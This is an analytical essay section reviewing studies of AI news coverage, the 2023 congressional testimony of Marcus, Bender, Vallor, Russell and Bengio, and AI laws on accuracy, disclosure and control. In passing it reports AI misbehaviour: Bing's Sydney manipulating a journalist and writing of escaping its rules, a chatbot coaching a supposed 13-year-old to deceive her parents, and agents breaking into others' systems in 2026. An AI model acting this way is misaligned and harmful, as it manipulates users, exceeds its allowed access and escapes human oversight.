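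The shift towards danger may partly reflect a change in who was writing about AI. Only about 1% of the sample's Fox News articles, for example, date from before the release. The sample also leaves out *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* because they charge for access, so it includes Roose's conversation with Sydney and the false accusation against Turley only where other sites picked them up. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, researchers who did include *The New York Times*, along with a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper, found the coverage more critical than complaints about media hype had led them to expect.

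In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) studied 671 headlines from British news outlets between 1 January and 30 May 2023. They developed themes from the headlines and assigned each headline to one. The largest theme was "impending danger", with 37% of headlines, followed by explanations of what the technology is (26%), its positive capabilities (13%) and its negative capabilities (11%).

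The 37% combines existential risk with other dangers, since its printed examples include a headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk as well as one about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". Headlines about chatbot errors are just as hard to isolate. The "negative capabilities" theme includes Bard's mistake about the telescope and ChatGPT's false claim that a mayor had gone to prison for bribery, but Roe and Perkins define the theme in one place as unethical uses of AI and in another as failures that have already happened. They also report no headlines with this theme from *The Times*, although one of their three examples comes from that newspaper. The theme's 11% is therefore a loose upper estimate of the share of headlines about chatbot errors.

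### Larger samples

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers news from 27 countries, published from January 2022 to October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out articles that described effects of AI, summarised each harm in a sentence and assigned each sentence to a category. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles in 157 outlets. Societal risks, mainly to the economy and politics, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%. An article could count in several categories.

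The figure for existential risk needs two adjustments. First, it is a share of only the articles that report some harm. Articles reporting existential risk make up a little under 3% of all 42,853 articles the researchers collected. Second, GPT-4o applied the category too often. In a sample that the researchers had coded by hand, it found 95% of the existential risks, but a quarter of the items it labeled existential were ones the researchers had put in other categories. The instructions printed in the paper define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently because of a copying error, but the high success rate suggests that the model relied on the category's name instead of that definition.

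The researchers left hallucination out of their main results because GPT-4o found only 56% of the cases they had marked by hand as "information risks", the category that covered it. They kept only categories where GPT-4o found at least 70%. In the sample of 1,060 items they coded themselves, information risks made up 5.09%, existential risks 3.58% and economic risks 13.21%.

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers switched to categories from a risk repository compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They again used GPT-4o, and this time its coding matched their own much more closely. The sample contained 12,385 articles from 105 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The misinformation category applied to 19% of the articles overall, and to between 15% and 22% in each country.

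| Study | Material | Coding | Misinformation | Other immediate harms | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles, May 2022 to May 2023 | Software, with 400 sentences coded by hand | No separate figure | No separate figure | About 1.9% mention artificial general intelligence |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 UK headlines, January to May 2023 | By hand | Within "negative capabilities" (11%) | Mostly within "impending danger" (37%) | Within the same 37% |
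| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles, January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o | Left out; 5% of hand-coded harms | Societal 51%, legal and rights 33% | 7% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles, January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o | 19% | Socioeconomic and environmental 36%, malicious use 33%, discrimination and toxic content 20% | No separate figure |

The 5% and 19% figures for misinformation differ partly because the first is a share of individual harms and the second a share of articles. An article in these samples yields about three harms on average and counts towards a category if any of them belongs there, which raises the 19% figure. The six-country category is also wider, since it includes the loss of a shared sense of reality as well as individual false statements. The two samples come from the same news database, cover the same months and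 overlap in all six countries, so they do not confirm each other independently.

A large number of alarming stories about AI in American newspapers is weak evidence that American journalists were especially alarmed about AI, because North American news is generally more negative in tone. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for the difference in tone. They also compared these articles with 4,000 that mentioned AI or matched the search by accident but were mainly about something else. In North America, the articles about AI were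 less negative than the others.

Much AI news covers subjects other than danger. Of the articles studied in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), 19% were about companies' technological development and 16% were about regulation and security.

### One headline in three categories

Suppose a newspaper had headlined its story about Roose's evening with Sydney "Bing chatbot tells journalist he doesn't love his wife". One coder could file it under falsehood, another under manipulation and a third under loss of control, and each would have read it correctly, because the episode fits all three framings.

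Having GPT-4o do the coding moves the choice to an earlier step. In both studies by Allaham and colleagues, the model first wrote a one-sentence summary of each harm and then gave each sentence exactly one label, so the wording of the summary could decide the result. Under their definitions, three reasonable summaries of the Sydney story would probably end up as follows:

| Summary of the harm | Six-country study | 27-country study |
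|---|---|---|
| The chatbot made unfounded claims about a journalist's marriage | Misinformation | Information risks, left out of the main results |
| The chatbot declared its love and pressed a journalist to leave his wife | Human-computer interaction | Mental and emotional risks |
| The chatbot departed from its developer's intentions and wrote of escaping its rules | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Existential risks, or poor performance |

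With the first summary, the story would count toward the misinformation total in one study but would not appear in the main results of the other.

System safety appeared in 19% of the articles in the six-country study, almost exactly as often as misinformation. That figure cannot be used to measure coverage of loss of control, because the category includes AI that works badly or that nobody can explain, as well as AI that pursues its own goals. Allaham and colleagues noticed that left-leaning American outlets tended to write about unreliable products under this heading, such as ChatGPT with its easily broken safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about the end of humankind.

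The manipulation framing spans two of the seven categories. Emotional dependence on chatbots falls under human-computer interaction, which also includes doctors trusting AI too readily and had the least coverage, at 9.3%. Scams that use AI to impersonate someone fall under malicious use, which had 33%. An article about Dennett's "counterfeit people" could fall into either category, depending on whether it focused on the machine or the person using it.

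### Prominence and timing

Counts like these roughly measure how prominent a subject was. They treat an article devoted to extinction the same as one that mentions it in passing, and a front-page story the same as a short item. Still, no plausible recoding would make existential risk as common as economic and political harm in the 27-country sample.

The first surge in British coverage came before the pause letter. Roe and Perkins found 38 headlines in January 2023, 133 in February and 127 in March. Bard's mistake and Roose's conversation with Sydney both happened in February. However, Roe and Perkins did not publish the themes month by month, and Allaham and colleagues combined almost three years of articles. Testing whether coverage of falsehood fell as coverage of extinction rose would require monthly counts of each, coded by the same rules throughout.

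*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) analyzes opinion articles in Swedish newspapers. From January 2023, the number of articles about short-term risks rose sharply. The number about long-term risks, such as an AI beyond human control, also rose, but only modestly. Most of the articles did not make a central argument about risk. The sample is small and comes from one country.

Article counts cannot show what readers believed afterwards or what officials did with the news. Finding out what readers believed takes experiments, such as the one on warnings of catastrophe that the University of Zurich has described. Counts are also a poor guide to what officials did, because a legislator may ignore a hundred articles and act on a single column or a conversation with an adviser.

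### Who was speaking

The evidence about whom journalists quoted is much weaker than the evidence about which topics they covered. Ryazanov and colleagues found that sentences reporting a statement, and sentences about people in leadership positions, became more common after ChatGPT's release. They took this as a sign that experts, executives and politicians had become more prominent, but did not check who was speaking. Some of the reported statements came from chatbots, because journalists had begun to write that an AI "said" something.

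Ryazanov and colleagues also summarise a study by Brennen and colleagues (2019), which covered thirty years of American and British news. The ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the attention given to such experts, and journalists favoured industry experts over academic ones. The study is about AI experts, so it does not measure how much coverage historians or philosophers received.

Other research also suggests that news coverage focuses on companies. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that 15 of the 20 most frequently mentioned names were connected with large technology companies, though a person or company can be mentioned without being quoted. *AI hype in journalism*, a set of notes on a 2026 study by Dodds and colleagues, reports that journalists relied on government officials when they wrote about automation, and on technology executives once the subject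 became "AI".

Only the Swedish analysis sorts people by academic discipline, and it does so for people who wrote opinion articles, not for those quoted by reporters. Academics seem to have led the debate in Sweden more than politicians did, but these academics include computer scientists.

None of this research gives separate shares for company executives, computer scientists and scholars from other fields, so the data don't show how much of the coverage came from that last group or which framing they promoted most. An article quoting Harari on the end of democracy and one quoting an AI researcher with the same prediction would look the same in all the large samples.

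## What the scholars told Congress

Congressional records identify the speaker of every remark, unlike the large news samples, which do not separate philosophers from engineers. Three of the scholars introduced earlier testified about AI in 2023. Gary Marcus spoke to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 16 May. Emily Bender appeared before two subcommittees of the House science committee on 18 October. Shannon Vallor testified to the Senate committee on homeland security on 8 November, at a hearing called "The Philosophy of AI".

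Legislators did not necessarily see these scholars as outsiders. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May hearing, introduced Marcus as "a leading voice in artificial intelligence", and Marcus later told another senator that he was an AI researcher. Vallor also counted herself as one, giving her view of extinction "along with many other AI researchers". Bender does not consider herself an AI researcher, according to TIME. Senators who trusted Marcus or Vallor may therefore have thought they were trusting an AI specialist.

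### Three diagnoses

Marcus argued that companies were releasing systems that were unreliable, persuasive and hard to control. In his opening statement at the Senate Judiciary Committee's May hearing, he warned of "persuasive lies" in elections and financial markets, and of chatbots that would covertly shape people's opinions (*Oversight of A.I.*, official transcript, 2024).

His evidence came mostly from recent incidents. He described the false accusation against a law professor and a suicide in which a chatbot seemed to have played a role. He also said that another chatbot had advised a user who claimed to be 13 on how to deceive her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man. He gave no figures for how often such incidents occurred. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about elections, Marcus cited a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their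 users' views. He thought this could happen without anyone intending it, because a model's answers depend on training text that the public cannot inspect.

Bender (2023) began *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* by calling "artificial intelligence" a marketing term. She preferred "automation", which prompts people to ask who is automating what, how well it works and who is responsible for the results. Her examples of automation included software that helps officials set bail, social media feeds, machine translation and "synthetic media machines" such as ChatGPT.

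She compared ChatGPT to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions with stock phrases. If someone asks it what to have for lunch, it may reply "Signs point to yes", so players soon learn to ask only yes-no questions. She argued that ChatGPT's users also phrase their input so that they can read whatever comes back as an answer. Drawing on linguistics, she explained that people understand language by imagining what a speaker wanted to convey, and that before ChatGPT they could safely assume that a coherent text had a human author. The comparison is a better explanation of ChatGPT's users than of the program, whose answers, unlike the toy's, depend on the question.

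Her description of text produced "without any commitment to its contents" is close to the Glasgow philosophers' later argument about bullshit. But she was more interested in finding somebody accountable for the output than in classifying it. Her list of seven harms began with the spread of synthetic media. The others were biased decisions, exploited workers and stolen data, environmental damage, surveillance, weaker social services, and the replacement of skilled jobs with insecure gig work. For these she cited published research and journalism, including an investigation of software that American courts use to assess defendants.

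In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, Vallor (2023) focused on self-government, by which she meant people's capacity to reason and decide together how to live. She thought AI threatened it in two ways. AI gave companies and institutions new powers that no law effectively governed, and talk of "superhuman" machines suggested that important decisions should no longer be left to humans. She said little about false information, writing that others had studied disinformation well and that some researchers thought AI fakes might matter less than cheaper kinds of political falsehood.

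To support the second claim, she quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling humanity the "biological bootloader" for a higher form of intelligence. She also objected to OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that surpasses people at most economically valuable tasks. A machine could meet that definition without a sense of justice or the ability to take responsibility, and she feared that people would come to see these qualities as dispensable.

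Vallor showed that this fear was old by quoting Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA. Her evidence that talk about AI has reduced anyone's confidence in democracy is much weaker. She conceded that AI was not why many young people had lost faith in democratic institutions, since in surveys they blamed their elected leaders.

### Marcus's warnings, sorted by framing

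It is hard to assign Marcus's opening statement to a single framing. It contains fourteen warnings, if a warning is any stretch of text about one danger, and if remarks about benefits, remedies and companies' motives do not count. One reasonable way to sort them is:

| Framing | Warnings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Persuasive lies in elections and markets; the accusation against the law professor; defendants who dismiss real evidence as invented; poor medical advice; search engines that make things up | 5 |
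| Manipulation | Chatbots that covertly shape opinions; the unseen influence of whoever chooses the training data; the suicide; the advice to a supposed 13-year-old; criminals who create "counterfeit people" | 5 |
| Loss of control | Auto-GPT, a program that lets language models act on the internet; machines "like bulls in a china shop"; makers who do not fully understand their systems and cannot guarantee safety | 3 |
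| Other immediate harms | Secrecy, poor protection of privacy and bias | 1 |

Another coder could decide several of these cases differently. Persuasive lies are false statements, but Marcus worried that people would use them to sway elections, so his warning could count as manipulation. Truth would then have four warnings and manipulation six. Treating Auto-GPT as an ordinary security problem, and the makers' ignorance as a lack of transparency, would leave loss of control with one warning. Loss of control ranks third either way, but neither of the other two framings has a secure lead.

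After describing the accusation, the suicide and the other incidents, Marcus compared the machines to bulls, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". He apparently saw false statements and dangerous advice as symptoms of poor control. The count also loses this connection when a coder puts the two in separate rows.

### Whether machines could escape control

Marcus told the senators that Auto-GPT frightened him. Developers outside OpenAI had built it a few weeks after OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to connect to outside software. It gave a language model access to the internet and to computer code, and he wanted an outside agency to check such products for security risks before release. His concern proved justified in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. He was less accurate about timing. He expected people to laugh in twenty years at how poorly the AI of 2023 reasoned,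 and suggested that artificial general intelligence might take fifty years, but three years later AI systems were proving famous mathematical conjectures.

Bender called discussions of "fantastical, malevolent, autonomous thinking machines" both "a deflection and a distraction". She argued that they blamed the technology instead of the people who made choices about it, and drew attention away from harms that were already happening.

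Her description does not fit the technical argument for concern. Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot is not malevolent and need not be conscious. The agents that entered systems without permission in 2026 did not have to be malevolent or conscious to do so. Her point about deflection has held up better, because human decisions and mistakes contributed to several of those incidents.

Vallor considered many claims about human extinction "wildly exaggerated and scientifically unsound". She thought that people who used them to draw attention away from climate change and nuclear weapons were doing serious harm. But she did not argue the point at length, because her main argument did not depend on it. If AI did threaten human survival, she reasoned, the worst response would be to believe that nobody could govern it. Ballantyne, the philosopher who wrote about epistemic trespassing, allows outsiders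 to make conditional claims like this one, which a philosopher can defend without knowing what future models will be able to do.

She also disagreed with those at the other extreme, such as Yann LeCun, an AI scientist at Meta, who had concluded that current tools posed no grave threat because they were unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. Vallor replied that the threat was grave but came more from the weakened state of democratic politics than from AI itself.

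As evidence that governments could cope, she cited nineteenth-century steamboats, which often blew up for reasons that even technical experts could not always predict or explain. The federal government began to regulate them in 1838 anyway. Its first attempts did not create the right incentives, and it took decades of adjustment to establish a culture of safety. This is a good answer to the objection that officials must fully understand a technology before they regulate it. It is less reassuring for anyone who fears an AI that nobody can stop, because steamboat regulation improved through trial and error, which would be impossible after an irreversible failure.

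### The remedies they asked for

Senator John Kennedy asked Marcus and the two company executives who testified with him to assume that some people in AI might kill everyone, by accident or on purpose, and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and funding for research on more trustworthy AI.

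Elsewhere in the hearing, Marcus supported licences, a cabinet-level organisation for AI and an international agency, though he admitted that the diplomacy was "over my pay grade". A month later, in *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), he also argued that Congress should update copyright law, because the existing law predated machines that could process human work quickly.

Bender asked for five things. People should always know when they are looking at synthetic media or when automation has affected a decision about them, which goes a little further than Harari's rule that AI must disclose that it is AI. Companies should document their training data and their systems' performance. It should always be clear which person or organisation is accountable for a system's output, and people it harms should have some recourse. Finally, she wanted national funding for research in the humanities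 and social sciences. That would benefit fields close to her own, but it is consistent with her view that the fields that study people have the expertise to understand harm to them.

Vallor wanted developers to assess a system's likely effects on fundamental rights before anyone used it, most urgently for systems that help public bodies make decisions. Her example was a Dutch scandal over AI and childcare benefits, which severely harmed thousands of innocent families and forced the government to resign in 2021. She also asked for independent audits after release, because a system's behaviour can change with its surroundings, and for better ways to contest decisions and get compensation.

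| | Marcus | Bender | Vallor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Companies releasing unreliable and persuasive systems without adequate checks | People mistaking automation for understanding, with nobody accountable | People losing confidence in their ability to govern themselves, and AI with them |
| Evidence | Recent incidents; early research on persuasion | Linguistics; research and journalism on automation | Political philosophy; the history of regulation; documented harms |
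| Loss of control | A problem already | A deflection and a distraction | Extinction claims exaggerated; the belief that AI is ungovernable dangerous |
| Main remedies | Review before release; monitoring and recall; safety research | Disclosure; accountability; recourse; research funding | Rights assessments; audits; liability and redress |

Bender and Vallor disagreed about who was to blame. Bender wanted to hold companies accountable for what their systems produced. Vallor blamed the political institutions that had failed to regulate the companies, comparing the companies to a dog that chases a child on a bicycle and the institutions to the owner who had not put it on a leash. The disagreement makes little difference in practice, because both wanted legislators to impose enforceable duties on companies.

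The scholars mostly asked for outside checks and for someone to hold responsible. These measures can apply whether a system misinforms people, manipulates them or escapes its operators, so Congress could have adopted them without deciding which scholar was right about the problem. None of the scholars' lists includes a legal duty to tell the truth like the one researchers at Oxford later proposed.

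### Russell and Bengio in July

On 25 July the subcommittee that had heard Marcus took evidence from two computer scientists, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) wrote that he had worked for a decade on "the problem of control", or how people can forever keep power over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are.

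Russell's spoken statement is in another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He recalled that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. He joked that humanity had responded as if aliens had emailed to announce their arrival and received an out-of-office reply. He repeated his argument about badly chosen objectives, using King Midas's wish for a golden touch as an example, and added that nobody even knew what the objectives of language models were.

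Bengio said that he and many other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He described four things that governments could try to influence:

- who has access to a powerful system
- whether it acts as people intend
- how capable it is
- how much it can do in the world, either directly or through people

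He asked for licences and liability rules, a large increase in safety research, and secure laboratories to develop defences against "rogue AIs". He estimated that the right regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, but nobody could check that figure against experience.

Both men's testimony centred on loss of control, but many of their remedies also dealt with falsehood and impersonation. Russell first proposed a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. He wanted systems to be subject to recall if they defamed real people or helped terrorists make biological weapons. He said developers could not use language models' lack of any notion of truth as an excuse. He also proposed a compulsory kill switch for systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers.

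When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about a law to protect people's names, images and voices, Bengio said that severe penalties deter people from counterfeiting money and that the penalties for "counterfeiting humans" should be at least as high. Daniel Dennett had made the same comparison, and Marcus had spoken of "counterfeit people" in May, on the day that *The Atlantic* published Dennett's essay. The idea had clearly reached specialists who feared loss of control, although the shared wording does not prove that Bengio or Marcus took it from Dennett. Bengio also suggested restricting social media accounts to people who had identified themselves, ideally in person. Eric Schliesser had warned that the fear of counterfeit people could lead to this kind of requirement.

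The senators also returned to false information in their questions. Blumenthal first asked about the 2024 election. Russell replied that a program could tailor a disinformation campaign to one person and do the same for a million people "before lunch", with far greater effect than messages sent to everyone. In the large persuasion experiments of 2025, such tailoring made messages only slightly more persuasive.

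### Phrases that senators repeated

Several of the witnesses' phrases came back from the senators in the same hearing, sometimes with a different meaning.

| Witness | Senator |
|---|---|
| Marcus: a "perfect storm" of irresponsible companies, wide release, weak regulation and unreliability | Blumenthal: "we do face that perfect storm" |
| Marcus: machines "like bulls in a china shop" | Blumenthal: "more like a bomb in a china shop" |
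| Marcus: "Democracy itself is threatened" | Dick Durbin: "democracy is threatened" |
| Marcus: "something like CERN", the European physics laboratory, for AI safety | Durbin: "the international arbiter of nuclear research, I suppose" |
| Russell: humanity is now "back in the office" | Blumenthal: "we have to be back in the office" |
| Russell: "not talking about a Ministry of Truth" | Blumenthal: "We don't want a Ministry of Truth" |
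| Bengio: "loss of control of superhuman AIs" | Blumenthal: superhuman AI "perhaps just a couple of years away" |

Blumenthal compared AI to a bomb, which is a weapon, rather than to a bull, which does damage because it is clumsy. He connected this with Hawley's earlier comparison of AI to the atom bomb. Marcus had CERN in mind as a model for a neutral, international safety organisation, but Durbin then asked how such a body could get the authority to regulate. Blumenthal said that all three July witnesses seemed to agree that superhuman AI was not decades away, and Bengio answered that it could be a few years or a couple of decades.

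Most of the repetition came from Blumenthal, and a chairman who repeats a witness's phrase may only be linking it to his next question. The senators also had their own concerns. Before Marcus spoke in May, Blumenthal had played a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He had then listed disinformation, impersonation fraud and housing discrimination among the harms, and called the loss of jobs perhaps the biggest nightmare. Marcus supplied examples and wording for concerns like these, but he did not introduce them. Even the order of remarks does not settle who influenced whom, because senators can read written statements in advance, as Blumenthal had in July.

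Senator Hawley raised one issue before the scholars did. At the July hearing, he brought up the treatment of workers in Kenya who had screened descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT, for average pay of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. He put a *Wall Street Journal* article about them into the record. In October, Bender cited what appears to be the same article as evidence of exploited labour.

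At the July hearing, Hawley had also given his own account of lost control, a "true nightmare" in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves. This is much closer to Bender's position than to Russell's, although Hawley is a conservative Republican and Bender is an academic critic of the industry.

### Companies and other witnesses

Company witnesses also influenced how senators talked, according to Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Leach analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including those of 16 May and 25 July. The six hearings had 21 witnesses and produced 15 hours of recordings.

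Leach first sorted the witnesses by affiliation. The next step was to mark statements in the transcripts, most of them about three lines long, and group them into themes. Two theories guided the work. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power can operate by shaping what people believe their interests to be, and Langdon Winner, a philosopher of technology, argued that general ideas about progress affect how societies govern a new machine. Leach found three understandings that company representatives often expressed and that senators shared:

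- AI has tremendous potential benefits, such as curing cancer.
- Its development is inevitable, so trying to stop it is pointless.
- American companies are advancing American values, and strict regulation could hold them back. Leach calls this "AI nationalism".

Leach observes that senators often left out company witnesses' qualifications. Altman, for example, said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Senators could also leave the qualifications out of warnings, as Blumenthal did in his remark about superhuman AI.

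The transcripts give good evidence that companies and senators shared these ideas, but weaker evidence that the senators got them from the witnesses. Blumenthal mentioned the promise of curing cancer in his opening remarks in May, before Altman spoke. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Companies may have influenced senators earlier and in private, since Blumenthal thanked Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery for meeting senators before the May hearing. Leach gives examples of each understanding but does not count them, so the study cannot show whether these understandings were more common than worries about elections or fraud.

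Leach also overstates the senators' reluctance to act, claiming that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI development or limit the companies' power. Blumenthal did say that a pause was not going to happen, but he proposed licences for companies engaged in high-risk development, and Altman asked for an agency that could license powerful models and withdraw the licence. A regulator with that power could slow a company down considerably.

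The size of the industry's presence depends on who counts as industry. In the text, Leach gives it as ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 people, with these labels:

| Label in the appendix | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry combined with academia or AI ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry, with or without a current academic post | 2 |
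| Academia, with no link to the technology industry | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

People with only the industry label make up 38% of the witnesses. Adding the three with a combined label raises the share to 52%, and adding the former employees raises it to 62%. The wider counts are poor measures of how well the industry's views were represented, because the three with combined labels, Marcus, Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, all criticised how companies were developing AI. Technology companies were still the largest single group.

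The appendix lists no philosophers. Vallor testified to a different committee, and so did Bender. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023) lists Bender on a panel with an official from the government's standards institute, an executive of the AI company Scale AI, and the co-head of the Institute for Progress. Two months later Bender and Hanna discussed the year's hearings on their podcast, and Bender called them "rich sources of hype", including exaggerated criticism as well as praise. Leach reached a similar verdict but relied on Bender's writings for much of the background, so the two verdicts are not independent.

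The industry coalition Chamber of Progress produced the broadest survey of that year's hearings. Its *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023) announced an analysis of 28 hearings, in which the group used an AI model to identify topics. Chamber of Progress has corporate partners but says they have no vote on its positions. It also took part in the debate by sending Blumenthal's subcommittee a letter for the May hearing.

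According to the study's author, Ruth Whittaker, lawmakers at first played faked recordings and talked about a new federal agency, but by December they were discussing specific harms and separate rules for different sectors. She presented this as a sign that Congress had studied the subject. The change also brought Congress closer to what some companies wanted, since Montgomery had opposed a new agency in May and asked for rules on particular uses of AI. The announcement gives no figures, so it does not show how large the change was.

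Chamber of Progress also found that Republicans were far more likely to talk about China and American competitiveness, and Democrats about discrimination, misinformation and labour. The division was not strict. In May, Hawley, a Republican, questioned the witnesses at length about language models that could predict voters' opinions and help campaigns change voters' behaviour.

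## What laws and declarations say about truth, manipulation and control

Congress has not created the AI agency, the licences or the general disclosure rules that witnesses asked for in 2023. Other authorities acted. China's internet regulator issued binding rules that July, President Biden signed an executive order in October, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York later passed laws of their own. These texts differ greatly in length and force, but the same three questions apply to each:

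- Must anyone make AI output accurate, or measure and report how accurate it is?
- Must anyone tell people that they are dealing with AI, or refrain from manipulating them?
- Must anyone keep AI systems under human control, or assess the risk of losing it?

A text that only expresses concern about disinformation, for example, imposes no duty.

Most duties in the AI Act depend on two categories. "High-risk" systems are mainly those that companies and authorities use in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. "General-purpose AI models with systemic risk" are the most capable models, which can perform many tasks and could cause large-scale harm. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk, but the model inside it may belong to the second category.

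| Text | Accuracy | Disclosure or manipulation | Human control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, draft rules on generative AI (April 2023) | Output must be true and accurate | Labels on synthetic content | No | Replaced in July 2023 |
| AI Disclosure Act, US House bill (June 2023) | No | A disclaimer on all AI output | No | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| China, final rules on generative AI (July 2023) | Providers must work to improve accuracy | Labels on synthetic images and video | No | In force since August 2023 |
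| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, US Senate (September 2023) | Companies would disclose models' accuracy | Notice to users; watermarks on deepfakes | Licences; "safety brakes" for high-risk uses | Outline only; never enacted |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | No | Federal guidance on labelling | Reports on models that might evade control | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | No duty | No duty | No duty, but names control as a risk | Not legally binding |
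| EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk systems only | Notice, marking and labels; ban on harmful manipulation | Oversight of high-risk systems; risk assessment for the most capable models | In force, with high-risk duties postponed |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | No | Assessment of harmful manipulation | Assessment of loss of control | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| US Executive Order 14319 (July 2025) | Language models that federal agencies buy | No notice to users | No | In force |
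| California SB 53 (September 2025) | No duty on output | No | Safety frameworks; incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 243 (October 2025) | No | Notice, reminders and a suicide protocol for companion chatbots | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | No | No | Safety frameworks; incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No | No | Voluntary government access before release | In force |
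| Three frontier AI proposals in Congress (2026) | None reported | None reported | Evaluations; power to block dangerous models | Not law |

Five of the fourteen rows in the table contain a proposed or enacted duty about accuracy, and eight contain one about disclosure or manipulation. The difference is modest, and the table covers only a selection of prominent texts. The difference is larger among the rules that now apply to chatbots offered to the general public. The EU, China and California all require some disclosure, but of the texts in the table, only China's final rules require companies to work on the accuracy of such a chatbot's answers.

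### Where the law asks for accuracy

The earliest and strictest demand for truth came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which published draft rules for generative AI (programs that produce text, images or sound) on 11 April 2023. Article 4 required generated content to be "true and accurate" and required providers to prevent false information. Under a literal reading, a single invented birthday would have put a provider in breach, so the safest way to comply would have been to refuse most questions.

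The final rules, which took effect on 15 August 2023, are less strict than the draft. Providers no longer have to ensure that content is accurate, but they must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make it more accurate and reliable. Similarly, the draft required providers to ensure that training data were true and accurate, while the final rules require them to improve the data in these respects. The final rules also exempt research and development that does not provide services to the public.

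Besides accuracy, that article requires content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that threatens state power. The same regulator therefore judges both whether a chatbot is accurate and whether it is politically acceptable.

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the accuracy duty for high-risk systems in Europe. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. This is fairly practical for a program that sorts job applications, because the provider can check its rankings against those of experienced recruiters. The duty would not have applied to ChatGPT when it accused Jonathan Turley, because answering a law professor's questions is not a high-risk use.

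Even this limited duty has not yet taken effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The legislators said they did this because the technical standards and national authorities that companies depended on were late.

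On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

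The demand to acknowledge uncertainty fits the statistical explanation of confabulation well, but the order blames ideology. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, because of how its developer had trained it. This explanation resembles Turley's suggestion that programmers' bias caused the false accusation against him, and it doesn't account for the errors that models make without any bias.

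The order works through contracts. An agency can end its contract with a company that breaks the principles and charge the company for removing the model. Officials must give companies latitude, and companies can comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions and evaluations behind a model. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 relies heavily on documents such as usage policies and descriptions of the model. In practice, a company can satisfy much of this duty of truth by disclosing information to the agency.

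Regulators have also used ordinary consumer law to address false output, again focusing on disclosure. The Italian competition authority objected that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, told users too little about the risk of false answers. Mondaq's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that DeepSeek had displayed only a generic notice that replies were "for reference only", and had not translated it into Italian. The authority accepted commitments from the company. Its complaint was about the inadequate warning, so a chatbot that made as many mistakes but warned users properly would have avoided it.

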